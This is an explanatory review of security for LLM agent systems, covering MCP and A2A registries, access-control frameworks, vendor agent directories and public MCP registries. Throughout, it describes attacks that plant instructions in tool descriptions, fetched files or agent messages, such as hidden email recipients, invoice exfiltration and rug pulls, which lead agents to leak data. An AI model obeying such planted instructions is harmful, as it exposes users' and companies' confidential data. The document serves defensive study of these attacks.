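# Registries, Access Control and Permissions for Securing LLM Multi-Agent Systems

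## Agents, tools and the attacks that registration is meant to stop

In language-model systems, a registry is a database that programs consult to find agents and tools. In many designs, only registered agents and tools may take part. An administrator adds the entries, decides which tools each agent may use, and revokes access when something goes wrong. Companies have long managed staff accounts and approved software in much the same way. Managing access is harder with language-model agents because they choose their tools while they work, based on descriptions that other people wrote.

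An agent is software in which a language model chooses the next step and can act by calling tools or other agents. A tool is a function or service outside the model, such as a database query or an email sender. In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange messages and divide a task. For example, one agent reads customer records, another removes the names, and a third stores the result. Agents now usually connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024.

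### One tool call through MCP

The MCP host is the application that a person uses, such as the code editor Cursor or the desktop version of Claude. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, either on the same machine or across a network. For each server, the host creates a client that carries messages between the host and that server.

Suppose someone asks for the weather in New York. The client has already sent the server a tools/list request, and the server has replied with a definition of each tool. The sample definition in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, contains a name (get_weather), a description in plain English and an input schema, a formal list of the parameters the tool expects. Li and Gao (2025) describe what happens next in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*. The host combines its standing instructions,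 the full list of available tools and the conversation so far into a single request to the model. The model matches the tool descriptions against the question and returns the name of one tool, with values for its parameters. The host then sends the server a tools/call request containing "get_weather" and "New York", receives the temperature and passes it to the model, which writes the answer.

The model alone chooses which tool to call. Li and Gao tested four popular hosts and found that the hosts did not independently verify the model's output. In one test, the model named a tool that no longer existed and remained only in the conversation history, and the host still tried to invoke it. By default, these hosts ask the user to confirm each call, but they also offer an auto-run mode that skips confirmation. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to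 refuse a call.

MCP connects agents to tools, and Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) for calls between agents. Each agent publishes an "Agent Card", a standard description of its identity and the services it offers. A second agent reads the card and hands over a task, which has a request number and a recorded state so that both sides can follow its progress. Like a tool description, the card can be false. Narajala, Huang and Habler (2025) warn in *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting* that a malicious agent can advertise abilities it lacks or pose as an agent that others trust.

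### Five security terms

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization decides whether that party may do what it asks. A payroll agent can prove its identity and still have no right to send email. MCP leaves much of both to developers. Since the July 2026 revision, each request carries the name and version of the client that sent it, such as "my-app" 1.0 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Any program can put any name in that field, so the name alone doesn't authenticate the client. According to the US National Security Agency's information sheet *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), many implementations omit authentication entirely, and those that include it often don't distinguish between, for example, permission to read a record and permission to delete it.

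Least privilege means that each party gets only the access its task needs. Zero trust goes further and treats no agent, tool or component as safe by default, so verification continues for as long as the system runs. Prompt injection is an attack on the model itself. An attacker places instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The text may arrive in the user's own input (direct injection) or in a web page, file or email that the agent fetches (indirect injection).

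### Why descriptions are a security matter

In MCP, a tool's description is the model's main evidence about what the tool is for and how to use it, and a model trained to follow instructions tends to follow the ones it finds there. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) calls the result a "semantic attack surface". Anyone who can edit a text field that the model reads can influence the agent without changing any code. In conventional software, by contrast, a false sentence in the documentation may mislead a programmer but does not change what the program does. The protocol does not validate the wording of descriptions, and the input schema contains nested description fields that a reviewer may never open.

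A tool's description can also affect how the model uses other tools. In one of Shen and colleagues' scenarios, a weather tool's description includes an instruction to add a hidden recipient whenever the model sends email. When the user later sends a confidential report with a legitimate email tool from a different server, the attacker receives a copy. This works even if nobody calls the weather tool, because its description is among the model's instructions as soon as the host fetches the tool list. Trail of Bits named the attack "line jumping" for this reason in *Jumping the line* (2025). Asking the user to approve each call comes too late to keep the description out of the model's instructions.

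MCP lets a server label its tools with annotations, such as whether a tool only reads data or can also destroy it. A malicious server can label a destructive tool as harmless. Model Context Protocol (2026) therefore describes every annotation as a hint and directs clients to distrust annotations unless they come from trusted servers. This leaves open which servers deserve trust, and an administrator's registry is one attempt to answer that question. The problem would remain under a different protocol. The software developer Simon Willison argued in April 2025 that it arises whenever a model has tools and may also read text from untrusted sources.

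### Tool squatting and rug pulls

Narajala and colleagues adapt the term "tool squatting" from domain squatting, the practice of registering web addresses that resemble someone else's. By their definition, an attacker squats on a tool by registering or describing it falsely in a multi-agent system, in order to mislead other agents or exploit how they find tools. The term also covers false claims about abilities and other resources. They list three ways to do this.

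The first attack is false registration, in which someone with administrative rights adds a fake tool or server to the registry and agents take the listing as a sign of approval. The second, description poisoning, alters the text that agents read about a genuine tool. Narajala and colleagues attribute both attacks to insiders. Outsiders can carry out the third, in which a spoofed server poses as a known one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes spoofing fairly easy, because tool names need to be unique only within a single server and, according to its specification, even the server's name may not be unique. Shen and colleagues give the example of "google-drive-connector" and "google_drive_connector", which a hurried developer could easily confuse.

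In a rug pull, by contrast, the tool is harmless when it passes review and becomes malicious later. In an example from Shen and colleagues, a developer installs a harmless calculator. Six months later, an attacker takes over the maintainer's account and adds instructions for stealing cloud credentials to the tool's description. The developer has already approved the tool and doesn't check it again. Description poisoning can therefore belong to either kind of attack, because a tool's description may be poisoned before or after approval.

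The distinction matters because a check at registration can catch a false tool but not a later change. The NSA recounts a demonstration in which a malicious server showed a benign instruction at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use. The server then extracted WhatsApp messages from a trusted server connected to the same client. Willison observed that some clients showed users the tool description at the start but did not tell them when it changed, and proposed that clients do both. A year later, the NSA still found that a trusted server could often gain new capabilities or data access without fresh approval. MCP servers can notify clients when the tool list changes, but the notification doesn't specify what changed, and in a rug pull the server sending it is the party under suspicion.

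### The "Data Aggregator" example

Narajala and colleagues describe a case inside a company. An internal MCP server offers a tool named Data Aggregator, accurately described as "Aggregates sales data from specified sources." The access policy allows a legitimate agent to use it. Agents learn about the tool only from the server, and no approved copy of the description exists elsewhere. The attacker is an insider, perhaps a disgruntled employee or someone with a stolen staff account.

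The insider first rewrites the tool's description to say that it "also sends a copy to the external_backup_service API for redundancy". The insider controls that service. Requiring a second person to approve every edit could have stopped the attack here, if the server enforced the rule. Narajala and colleagues consider several ways the insider could change the description, including direct access to the server and a weak update mechanism. An insider with direct access might bypass the approval step.

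Next the agent fetches the description, and its model treats the backup as an intended feature. Authentication does not help because both the server and the agent are genuine, and authorization does not help because the policy already permits this agent to use this tool. Comparing the text the server sends with an approved text would have worked. Narajala and colleagues propose a central registry, controlled by administrators, to supply that approved text.

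The example is less definite about how the data then leaves the company. In one version, the tool's original code still does its ordinary work, and the agent "might" make a separate call that sends the sales figures to the outside service. In the other, the insider has also altered the code, and the tool sends the copy itself. These attacks need different defenses. A rule that confines the agent to registered tools would block the extra call. Rules about the agent's calls would not stop an altered tool from sending the data, because the agent has only made a permitted call to a permitted tool; the company would need to restrict the server's own outgoing connections. An insider who can change the code also has less reason to change the description, and if the description is unchanged, comparing descriptions would reveal nothing.

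Narajala and colleagues analyzed this only in theory and left simulated attacks for later work. Microsoft (2026) has since described a similar attack, built on techniques that it says defenders observed in 2026 against a growing range of company agents. In its example, a finance team connects its agent to an outside service that checks suppliers' bank details. An update to that service leaves the tool's name and visible summary unchanged but hides new instructions in the description, telling the agent to fetch the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarize them, and attach the summary to the next request as an extra parameter. An analyst asks a routine question about a supplier and gets a normal answer, while the service passes the summary on to the attacker.

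In this version, the rule against unregistered destinations fails because the data travels inside a permitted call to an approved server. Reviewing the tool's description again after it changed would have caught the attack. A check that rejects any parameter absent from the tool's approved definition, or a filter that looks for financial data in outgoing calls, would probably have caught it too. Microsoft recommends that companies review changes to a tool's description as strictly as changes to the agent's system prompt.

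### What a registry can reach

The most detailed inventory for judging how much of the whole problem these attacks represent is MCP-38, a taxonomy by Shen and colleagues that lists 38 threats to MCP systems. They searched the specification for anything an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust, compared the candidates with existing security frameworks, and kept only those for which they found evidence of a successful attack, in a laboratory or in real use. They sorted the threats into five categories by the kind of remedy each needs. They do not assess registries as such, so the right-hand column below is an inference from their definitions.

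| Category | Examples | Remedy | What a registry can contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Semantic manipulation | Poisoned descriptions (MCP-10), look-alike tool names (MCP-13) | Screening of tool definitions | Approved descriptions and reserved names |
| II. Prompt injection | Instructions in fetched data (MCP-20), harmful chains of harmless tools (MCP-17) | Separation of outside content from instructions | Very little |
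| III. Identity, trust and supply chain | False identity (MCP-01), rug pulls (MCP-16), unauthorized servers (MCP-18) | Signatures and mutual authentication | A great deal, if checks continue after listing |
| IV. Access control and drifting goals | Excessive permissions (MCP-05), users who approve without reading (MCP-23) | Enforced policies and limits at run time | Identities for permission rules to refer to |
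| V. Data theft and overuse of resources | Data leaks through tool output (MCP-24), runaway costs (MCP-33) | Monitoring of data flows, quotas | Mainly a list of what to monitor |

Category III contains about a dozen of the 38 threats, and registration mainly addresses these. To counter unauthorized servers, Shen and colleagues recommend mandatory registration and a catalogue of approved servers. Tool squatting belongs to both Category I, which includes false identities, and Category III, which includes poisoned descriptions. The counts don't measure how often each attack occurs, so Category III does not necessarily account for a third of the danger.

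Category II most clearly shows the limits of registration. In a 2025 incident that Shen and colleagues cite, attackers placed files with hidden instructions in public repositories on GitHub, the code-sharing site. A developer's assistant read one of these files with an ordinary repository tool, then used a second tool to send out data from private repositories. A registry could have vetted both tools without finding a problem, because the instructions were in the file. Registration also doesn't stop MCP-36, a threat specific to multi-agent systems. In the customer-records example, an attacker who compromises the first agent can have it add a note telling the second to send a copy of the records to a given address before removing the names. All three agents are registered, and the second has good reason to accept messages from the first.

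Other products fill only some of these gaps. Shen and colleagues compared five security tools, three that scan MCP servers before use and two that filter traffic as it passes, and reported that together they cover at most 18 of the 38 threats. However, their tool-by-tool lists include only ten distinct threats. False identity, unauthorized servers and instructions in fetched data are not among them.

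## How an administrator-run registry handles agents and tools

Narajala and colleagues designed their registry for use inside a company. An agent or tool needs approval from the application-security team, a two-person review or an automated process. An administrator must then register it before it can take part. The design combines this registry with permission rules, temporary credentials and logging.

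### Five services

The framework has five services behind a common entry point. Programs reach them by sending requests to addresses such as /tools and /agents. Each address is restricted according to what it allows a program to do, since an agent that could write to the registry could approve itself.

| Service | What it holds or does | Address | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Registry | Keeps entries for approved tools and answers searches | /tools | Administrators add, change and delete; agents search and read |
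| Agent Registry | Keeps profiles of approved agents and confirms their identity | /agents | Administrators |
| Access Control | Keeps policies and decides on requests | /policies and /access | Administrators write policies; agents request access |
| Credential Management | Issues and revokes temporary credentials | /credentials | Only the framework's own services |
| Monitoring | Logs registrations, searches, requests and credentials | /monitor | Not specified |

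Administrators log in separately from agents. Tools' keys normally stay in a secrets manager, a separate protected store, and the Tool Registry only refers to it. Someone who copies the tool database therefore doesn't get the keys.

### Registering a tool

Narajala and colleagues use a text summarizer as their example. The administrator submits most of the entry below to /tools, and the registry calculates the trust score, a rating of how risky the tool is.

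| Field | Entry for the summarizer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| tool_id | tool_text_summarizer_v1 | Lets policies refer to the tool |
| name and description | "Text Summarizer", with a sentence on what it does | Tells agents what the tool is for |
| api_endpoint | The summarizer's web address | Tells agents where to send calls |
| auth_method and auth_config | An API key in a header named X-API-Key | Specifies how callers identify themselves, with a placeholder for the temporary credential |
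| parameters | Input and output formats | Defines a valid call |
| version | 1.0.0 | Identifies the release |
| dependencies | Two software components with their versions | Allows a search for known flaws |
| trust_score and time of last update | 92, from April 2025 | Lets policies and agents exclude risky tools |
| owner and tags | A language-processing team; "text", "summarization", "nlp" | Names a contact and helps searches |

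The service validates the input and stores the entry. Narajala and colleagues don't define this validation, but they suggest that automated checks, such as checking the tool's address, could supplement the administrator's review.

The description is the most important field for tool squatting. In the Data Aggregator case, agents had only the server's own description to rely on. Here the registry keeps the description that the administrator approved, and only an administrator can change it. But the entry has no field for a digital fingerprint of the tool's code, so an insider could replace the program at the same address without changing the entry.

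### Registering an agent

To register an agent, the administrator supplies a name, a description, one or more roles and an initial list of tools, called allowed_tools. The Agent Registry generates a unique agent_id. It also stores who created the profile, when it was created, when it was last updated and, in some versions, a count of the agent's requests.

Roles save administrators work, because a single policy for the role "analyst" covers every agent with that role. An agent may use a tool only if the tool is on the agent's allowed_tools list and a policy also permits the use, so giving an agent a new tool can require changing both the list and a policy.

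The profile has no field for the agent's language model or system prompt, so a developer could replace either one and the agent would keep its identity and permissions. Because an agent's behavior depends heavily on both, a company might reasonably want to review the agent again after such a change.

The newly registered agent then receives an initial credential to identify itself to the framework. The credential can be an API key (a secret string) or a JSON Web Token (JWT), which is digitally signed text containing the agent_id. The signature makes it possible to detect a forged or altered token, but someone who steals a genuine one can still make requests in the agent's name.

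### Approval as the main check

Narajala and colleagues write that "the primary verification step is the administrative action of registration itself." The software treats an agent or tool as legitimate because an administrator registered it. They recommend that the administrator also scan code and check proof of ownership, but the framework does not depend on either.

An administrator-run registry stops an outsider from announcing a fake tool to the company's agents. The spoofed "google_drive_connector" from the previous section would not appear in the registry unless an administrator added it. If a hurried administrator did add it, agents would find it, a policy could permit its use, and the framework would issue credentials for it, all as designed. Narajala and colleagues assume a trusted administrator and acknowledge that security depends on that person's diligence.

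### What an agent can find

An agent must identify itself before it can search /tools. The framework looks up the policies for that agent and returns only the tools it might be allowed to use. For example, a payroll agent would not see a tool for editing source code. The registry can digitally sign its responses so that the recipient can verify where they came from.

Filtering also reduces the risk of line jumping, because the model receives fewer tool descriptions. This helps only if the agent gets all its tools through the registry, since an agent that also connects directly to an MCP server will receive whatever descriptions that server sends.

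An agent has to request permission each time it uses something it finds in the search results, and the answer can depend on the time of day or on how many requests the agent has already made.

### One request in eleven steps

The sample policy for the summarizer covers all agents with the role "analyst" and one agent by name, agent_id_123. It permits the scopes "read" and "execute" and sets a limit of 1,000 requests a day, a minimum trust score and a daily time window that closes at 17:00 UTC. Suppose agent_id_123 tries to summarize a document within the permitted hours and has the summarizer on its allowed_tools list.

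1. The agent sends a request to /access for tool_text_summarizer_v1 with the scope "execute", and includes its JWT.
2. The framework verifies the JWT and reads the agent_id from it.
3. The Agent Registry confirms that the agent_id is valid and returns the agent's profile, including its roles and allowed_tools.
4. The Access Control Service retrieves the policies that apply to this agent, its roles, the tool and the scope.
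5. The service compares the request with the policies' conditions and checks that the tool's current trust score is high enough.
6. If everything passes, the framework forwards the request to the Credential Management Service.
7. The Credential Management Service produces a short-lived credential in the form that the tool expects, such as an API key from the secrets manager or a JWT with a narrow scope.
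8. The framework returns the credential to the agent.
9. The agent calls the summarizer at its own address and presents the credential.
10. The credential expires automatically, unless the framework revokes it sooner.
11. The Monitoring Service logs all the steps, with the agent_id, the tool_id and details of the policy.

In step 9 the agent contacts the tool directly. The framework has decided whether the agent may use the summarizer, but it does not receive the document the agent sends. The events that Narajala and colleagues list for logging include requests and credentials, but not the content of calls. An agent that put customer records into a permitted call would therefore leave a log that looks normal.

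The tenth step also depends on the tool. An ordinary API key works until its issuer cancels it, so if the summarizer accepts only such keys, fetching one from the secrets manager at the last moment doesn't make it short-lived. Narajala and colleagues note that tools may differ in their support for temporary and narrowly scoped credentials.

The same procedure can cover MCP and A2A. An administrator registers each MCP server, and an agent presents its temporary credential when it connects to one. The server can check the credential itself or have the Access Control Service check it. For A2A, the framework generates Agent Cards only for registered agents and tools, and an agent needs approval through /access before it delegates a task.

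### Three refusals

Narajala and colleagues describe only a successful request, but their rules also determine when the framework refuses one.

Suppose first that a developer connects an agent without registering it. The agent has no valid JWT, so it can't search for tools, and the framework rejects its request at step 2. If the developer already knows the summarizer's address, the agent can still try to call the summarizer directly. The summarizer itself must then refuse the call because the credential is missing.

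Suppose a registered agent with the role "analyst" has a valid JWT and the policy covers its role, but its allowed_tools list omits the summarizer. The framework still denies a request to use the summarizer, because it checks the list in the profile it retrieves in step 3. This protects a company that writes a policy too broadly, but it also blocks legitimate work when someone forgets to list a tool.

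Finally, agent_id_123 asks for the summarizer at 17:30 UTC. The agent and tool are both registered and the tool is on the agent's list, but the time condition fails in step 5, so the framework issues no credential. A request at 16:59 would succeed. The agent could then use its credential after 17:00 until it expired, unless the tool checked the policy again. Narajala and colleagues don't specify how long a credential lasts or how many calls it allows. If an agent can reuse a credential, it can call the tool more times than it is allowed to request access.

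### A design without measurements

The paper contains a design and a sketch of an implementation, but no measurements. The sketch names common components, including PostgreSQL as the database and Redis, a fast data store, for caching and rate limits. Narajala and colleagues expect the security checks to delay requests but do not estimate by how much. They report no trial in a company or test against attackers. They base their case for the framework on its structure, arguing that an outsider who cannot write to the registry cannot place a false tool in its search results. The argument is sound on that point, but it doesn't establish how often administrators would approve a bad tool or how often agents would find a way around the registry.

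They say the framework mainly secures the search for a tool and the start of access. It does not protect against flaws in an approved tool, and it does not fully protect against an attacker who takes over a trusted agent.

### Three company directories

Amazon, Google and Microsoft now sell directories that implement parts of this design. Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2026), announced on August 31, 2026 that its Agent Registry was generally available. The registry lists agents, MCP servers, tools and "skills", which are reusable instructions for agents. Google Cloud's *Agent Registry overview* describes Google's Agent Registry as a central catalog of agents, MCP servers and tools.

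Microsoft has moved its main list of agents into Agent 365, a system for managing agents across a company. Entra Agent ID still provides the agents' identities and controls their access. Microsoft made the change after customers found agent information spread across several administrative sites.

The companies promote their directories partly as a way to find and reuse existing work. In a customer statement published by AWS, the chief information officer of Southwest Airlines says that moving from dozens of scattered agents and tools to one catalog significantly reduced duplicated development. The statement contains no figures and is not about attacks.

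### Who may register

Narajala and colleagues have administrators write and approve registry entries. In Amazon's registry, people other than administrators can write entries, but each entry still needs approval. AWS's *Concepts and terminology* describes four roles: an administrator sets up the registry; a publisher, usually the developer of an agent or tool, drafts and submits an entry; a curator approves or rejects it; and consumers, who may be people or agents, search the approved entries.

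An administrator can also switch the review off. AWS's *Comprehensive registry migration guide* describes a setting, APPROVE_ALL, that approves every submitted entry automatically. Without such a rule, an entry needs approval. Review is therefore assured only where automatic approval is off, even though AWS tells consumers that they can trust everything they find because someone has reviewed it.

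When review is on, the registry notifies the customer's own review system, which runs its checks and sends back a decision. AWS supplies no ready-made review procedure, but recommends at least a search for duplicates, a security scan and a human approver. It acknowledges that curators currently have only the information publishers provide, and plans to add security assessments to the approval process.

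According to Google Cloud's *Roles and permissions*, users with an administrator or editor role can register agents and MCP servers. Users with the viewer role can only search and read. None of the four predefined roles is a separate approver role, so a company that wants a second person to check new entries would have to arrange that itself.

Google Cloud's *Register agents* explains that certain Google services add agents to Google's registry automatically, either by default or when a developer chooses this at deployment. Automatic registration works only inside the governance project, the part of a company's Google Cloud account where the registry operates. Someone must manually register agents that run in other projects, on the company's own computers or with other providers.

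In Microsoft's registry, administrators can register agents. A preview feature also lets them connect the registry to outside platforms and choose whether to import agents from those platforms automatically. Separate roles allow a person to see all agents ("AI Reader") and to change agent identities ("Agent ID Administrator").

Narajala and colleagues' framework requires an agent to have a registry entry before it can take part, but with automatic registration in the company directories, an agent may already be running when its entry appears. Amazon's registry can detect agents and MCP servers across all of a company's accounts and create draft entries for review. Drafts do not appear in consumers' searches, but the agents they describe are already running. Detection helps administrators find agents that teams deployed without telling them. For now, it covers only Amazon's AgentCore services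 for running agents and connecting tools, but AWS plans to extend it to other places where teams run agents.

### What the directories record

An entry in Amazon's registry includes a display name, a unique name, a type and, if the publisher supplies one, a version. An agent's entry usually contains its A2A Agent Card. An MCP server's entry contains the server's definition and can include the definitions of its tools. Administrators can add their own fields, such as the sensitivity of the data involved.

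The registry checks standard agent and MCP entries against the format of the relevant protocol. This catches missing or malformed fields, but not a harmful instruction in a well-formed description. The registry also prevents two entries from having the same name and version. However, this rule does not apply to display names, and it allows both "google-drive-connector" and "google_drive_connector" because the names are different, so a curator still has to notice the resemblance.

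If a publisher edits an approved entry, the entry returns to draft status and must be approved again. A separate audit log keeps the history of actions. A tool's code can change without an edit to its entry, in which case this rule does not require a new approval.

A manual registration in Google's system stores the agent's address and configuration. The registry then creates a read-only entry that others can search. It also generates the agent's identifier for Google Cloud security policies, similar to the tool_id or agent_id in Narajala and colleagues' policies.

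Entries in Microsoft's inventory include an agent card with the agent's skills and capabilities, according to the security company Semperis. The inventory covers agents from other makers and agents without an Entra identity. For agents with an Entra identity, Entra can also record a sponsor, a person responsible for the agent. Microsoft offers a procedure that notifies managers and transfers the responsibility automatically when a sponsor changes jobs or leaves the company. Narajala and colleagues' agent profile names the person or organization responsible, but they don't describe how to replace someone who leaves.

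### What the directories enforce

Amazon's registry controls who may search it and who may publish or approve entries, but not yet how agents use the tools they find. A developer who finds a tool receives its address and information about how to log in. The developer then requests access through the company's own procedure, obtains credentials and calls the tool. AWS plans to add central policy enforcement for those calls. Amazon sells separate products for agent identities, gateways and policies, so a company can assemble more of the five-service design than the registry alone provides.

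The search results are also less selective than those in Narajala and colleagues' framework. Anyone with permission to search an Amazon registry sees every approved entry. AWS acknowledges that this becomes a problem when a catalog holds hundreds of entries of differing sensitivity, and it plans to filter results by the searcher's identity. Until then, a company can create separate registries, but it must maintain each one.

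Microsoft relies on Entra for most enforcement. Administrators can grant an agent a package of permissions and write Conditional Access policies, which determine whether the agent may sign in to a resource. One ready-made policy blocks agents that Microsoft's system rates as high-risk. Microsoft also supports Entra identities for agents that run on Amazon's or Google's cloud. But an agent can appear in Agent 365 without an Entra identity, and Entra then has no agent identity to apply these rules to. The access controls require a specific license, but viewing the inventory does not.

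Registration can also determine whether an agent works. When Microsoft replaced its older registration interface, it warned in *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* that agents registered only through that interface would stop working unless someone registered them again by June 15, 2026.

Google's arrangement comes closest to applying registry entries to individual calls. The registry identifies agents and tools, and a separate product, Agent Gateway, checks traffic between them. An agent identifies itself to the gateway with a digital certificate. The gateway applies the company's policies, which can distinguish between tools on the same MCP server. In an example from Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview*, a customer-support agent may read support tickets but not delete or update database records. If one rule allows an action and another denies it, the denial takes precedence.

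Policies can also refer to a tool's annotations. Google Cloud's *Configure IAM agent policies* includes a sample rule that lets an agent use a GitHub tool only if the tool is labeled read-only. Since a server can mislabel its own tools, such a rule is reliable only if the server is trustworthy or a reviewer has checked the label.

Google's newer type of gateway policy can allow calls to unregistered destinations if an administrator specifies them, for example by host name. An administrator can also run the gateway in a test mode that does not block calls that break the rules. Google recommends this mode for trying out new policies, so a company must later switch to enforcement for the rules to take effect. Even then, the gateway handles outgoing requests only from agents configured to use it, according to Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to external MCP*.

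## Checks before a tool is listed

Inside a company, the person who approves a tool can usually find out which colleague built it, but public registries take submissions from strangers. Companies may depend on public registries too. When the project that maintains the Model Context Protocol standard launched one in September 2025, it invited companies to build private registries from its data.

A registry can check whether a tool's publisher owns the name it is listed under, whether the listing points to the publisher's own code, and whether the tool is safe. Suppose a criminal buys the domain weather-tools.example and lists a password-stealing program under that name. The criminal owns the name and wrote the code, but the tool is unsafe. An honest developer can also own the name and write the code but leave a serious flaw that makes the tool unsafe. If a hobbyist lists a bank's genuine,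 well-made server under the hobbyist's own name, the hobbyist owns the name and the tool is safe, but the code belongs to the bank.

### Proof of a name

The official MCP Registry keeps an entry for each public server, with its name, its location and instructions for starting it. The code is stored elsewhere, either in a package registry such as npm, which distributes JavaScript programs, or on a server that the publisher runs. Every name begins with a GitHub account or a web domain, and the Model Context Protocol documentation describes three ways for publishers to prove they control that account or domain.

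The first is a GitHub login. A publisher who signs in as "alice" can publish names that begin with io.github.alice. Only an organization's owners can publish in its name. Previously, any member could publish servers under the organization's name or overwrite existing ones.

The owner of a domain can prove control of it through DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. The owner creates a pair of cryptographic keys, publishes one in the domain's DNS settings and keeps the other secret. At login, the owner's software signs a timestamp with the secret key, and the registry checks the signature against the public key. The HTTP method works the same way, except that the public key is in a file at a fixed address on the website. With either method, the owner of example.com can publish under com.example.

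These methods stop a stranger from publishing as com.example, but not under a look-alike name, because anyone can open a GitHub account with such a name and prove control of it.

### Proof of a package

The registry answers the second question by checking inside the package. According to Model Context Protocol's *Package Types*, an npm package must contain the exact name of its registry entry in a field called mcpName. Packages for Python, .NET and Rust carry the name in their README, the introductory document that comes with the code. Container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, carry it in a label. Only someone who can publish a new version of the package can add the name, so a stranger can't claim a popular package as their own, though they can still copy its code into a new package and put the required name in that.

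The check is weaker for MCPB files, which are ready-to-install bundles that developers post on GitHub or GitLab. The download address must contain "mcp", and the entry must include a SHA-256 hash, a digital fingerprint of the file. The registry doesn't compare the hash with the file, but MCP clients do before installing it. A match shows that the user received the file the publisher listed, but not who made it.

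Both kinds of proof have had flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in the check on container images. If the outside service that stored an image was too busy to respond, the registry skipped the check and accepted the listing. Any logged-in publisher could therefore attach their own name to an image they didn't control. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45781* adds that for other package types, the registry treated a missing response as a failed check, and that version 1.7.9 of the registry software fixed the flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44428* (2026) describes a flaw in GitHub-based proof of a name. A login token meant for one installation of the registry software also worked at another, so whoever controlled a hostile installation could publish under a victim's GitHub name elsewhere.

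### What the official registry leaves to others

The official Model Context Protocol registry leaves security scanning to the package registries that store the code and to the marketplaces that copy its entries. The project calls its moderation "quite permissive" and warns users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work at all, but they keep buggy servers and those with known security flaws.

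The project intends marketplaces such as GitHub's to select from the entries and add their own ratings or checks. Applications should connect to those marketplaces, not directly to the official registry. When the maintainers remove a server, they normally mark its entry "deleted" but leave the data readable, so each marketplace must notice the change and decide what to do. Model Context Protocol suggests fetching new data about once an hour. A marketplace that does so less often, or ignores the status, could keep offering malware after the maintainers have removed it.

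The registry's working group is also small. Its April 2026 charter, published by Model Context Protocol, lists four members, three of them maintainers, and a weekly thirty-minute meeting. The charter rules out ranking servers on behalf of users and gives no target date for ending the preview phase. In late November 2026, the documentation still described the registry as a preview and warned that its data might be reset.

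Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the whole registry as it stood in August 2026 and found that 2,548 of its 21,643 servers pointed to source-code repositories that no longer existed. Some of these servers may still work, since a package can remain available after its repository is gone. For anyone worried about poisoned descriptions, a more serious gap is that the entries don't include tool definitions, so a reviewer sees a description of the server but not the text that the model will read about each tool.

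Kraishan therefore searched the source code, which was available for 14,353 servers, for hidden instructions in the tool descriptions. The search found none, but it relied on known patterns and could have missed disguised instructions. After a correction for false alarms, about 7.6% of these servers had a serious weakness, in most cases because they accepted connections without authentication.

### 67,057 servers in six registries

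Independent registries existed before the official one. Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six of them in late June and early July 2025. Four of the six (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP) are mainly indexes that link to code hosted elsewhere, nearly always on GitHub. The other two, Smithery and npm, store the files themselves. For the four indexes, Li and Gao followed the link in every listing and checked on GitHub whether the account and the code still existed. They also searched 5,659 sample configurations on mcp.so for leaked credentials, and wrote a program, MCPInspect, to analyze the code they could download.

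The study found 1,379 dead links, ranging from 0.14% of listings on Pulse MCP to 6.75% on mcp.so. A dead link becomes a security risk when someone else can take over its address. GitHub releases the name of a deleted account after 90 days. A stranger who registers that name can put new code at the old address, and the registry will still show the same listing. Of the dead links, 212 were open to this kind of takeover.

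A similar takeover is possible when a developer renames their GitHub account. GitHub redirects visitors from the old address to the new one, so the listing appears to work. But anyone can register the old account name and recreate the repository, which ends the redirect. Li and Gao counted 304 servers with this problem. For 139 of them, a server with the same name was also listed under the developer's new account, so users could easily choose the listing open to takeover.

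Requiring a GitHub login to publish a tool would not have prevented either takeover, because a login only proves who controls the account that day, and the account may change hands later. Li and Gao attribute the problem to the lack of continuing ownership checks.

The credentials leaked because the site mcp.so offered developers a template configuration with a space for a GitHub token, and some developers pasted in their own. Li and Gao found nine tokens, five of them still valid in July 2025. An attacker with a valid token could alter the code at its genuine address, and checks of the name and package would still pass. Li and Gao reported the leak to mcp.so and received no reply. When they collected the data again, they found only one token, which had expired.

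MCPInspect identified 833 servers with exploitable flaws, such as a tool that runs text supplied by the model as code. Li and Gao checked 41 of the 377 flagged servers from mcp.so by hand and confirmed 37. This analysis covered only the four indexes and only tools written in common ways in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, so the 833 are not a share of all 67,057 servers. The total is the sum of the results for each registry, so a server listed in two of them may be counted twice.

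Only 18 servers had suspicious tool descriptions. Most were demonstrations, including one that teaches people about insecure servers. Five others had instructions for the model to call a second tool, which can go wrong when two servers use the same tool name. This search looked for telltale wording, as Kraishan's did a year later. Both results suggest that crude description poisoning is rare in public registries and that careless programming is much more common.

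### Uploading a malicious server

In *Beyond the Protocol*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested what registries would accept. They built a weather server whose single tool looked ordinary but called a function with a misspelled name, hidden far down in the code. The function was harmless and marked where an attacker would put harmful code. They stated in the README that the server simulated malicious behavior and explained how.

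Smithery, MCP.so and Glama all accepted the server without a warning, and Glama labeled it "safe to use". The hidden function contained no real malware, so a scanner looking for dangerous code had little to find, and the label was arguably right about the code. But anyone who read the README would have had reason to reject the server. This was a single submission in 2025, so it doesn't show how often these platforms miss working malware or what they check now.

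The same researchers then tested whether users would do better. They recruited 20 people, including students, developers, researchers and security specialists, and gave them an imitation marketplace with 13 servers, four of them malicious. In the first task, participants chose servers for a travel-planning agent without knowing that any were dangerous. Fifteen of the 20 (75%) chose at least one malicious server. This was no better than chance, since they picked about three servers each, and three random picks would include a malicious one about 71% of the time.

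Next, the researchers revealed that four servers were malicious and asked the participants to find them. One person found all four, and eight found none. Together they made 23 correct identifications out of a possible 80, slightly fewer than the 25 or so expected if each had named four servers at random, even though 14 participants said they had examined the source code. Training seems to have helped. The six people with security roles found 2.2 malicious servers on average, though one of them found none, and the 14 without security roles found 0.7.

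In interviews, 80% of participants said the platforms should act as gatekeepers. At least 14 said star ratings, "verified" icons and similar assurances made them more trusting, so a mistaken "safe" label may do more damage than no label.

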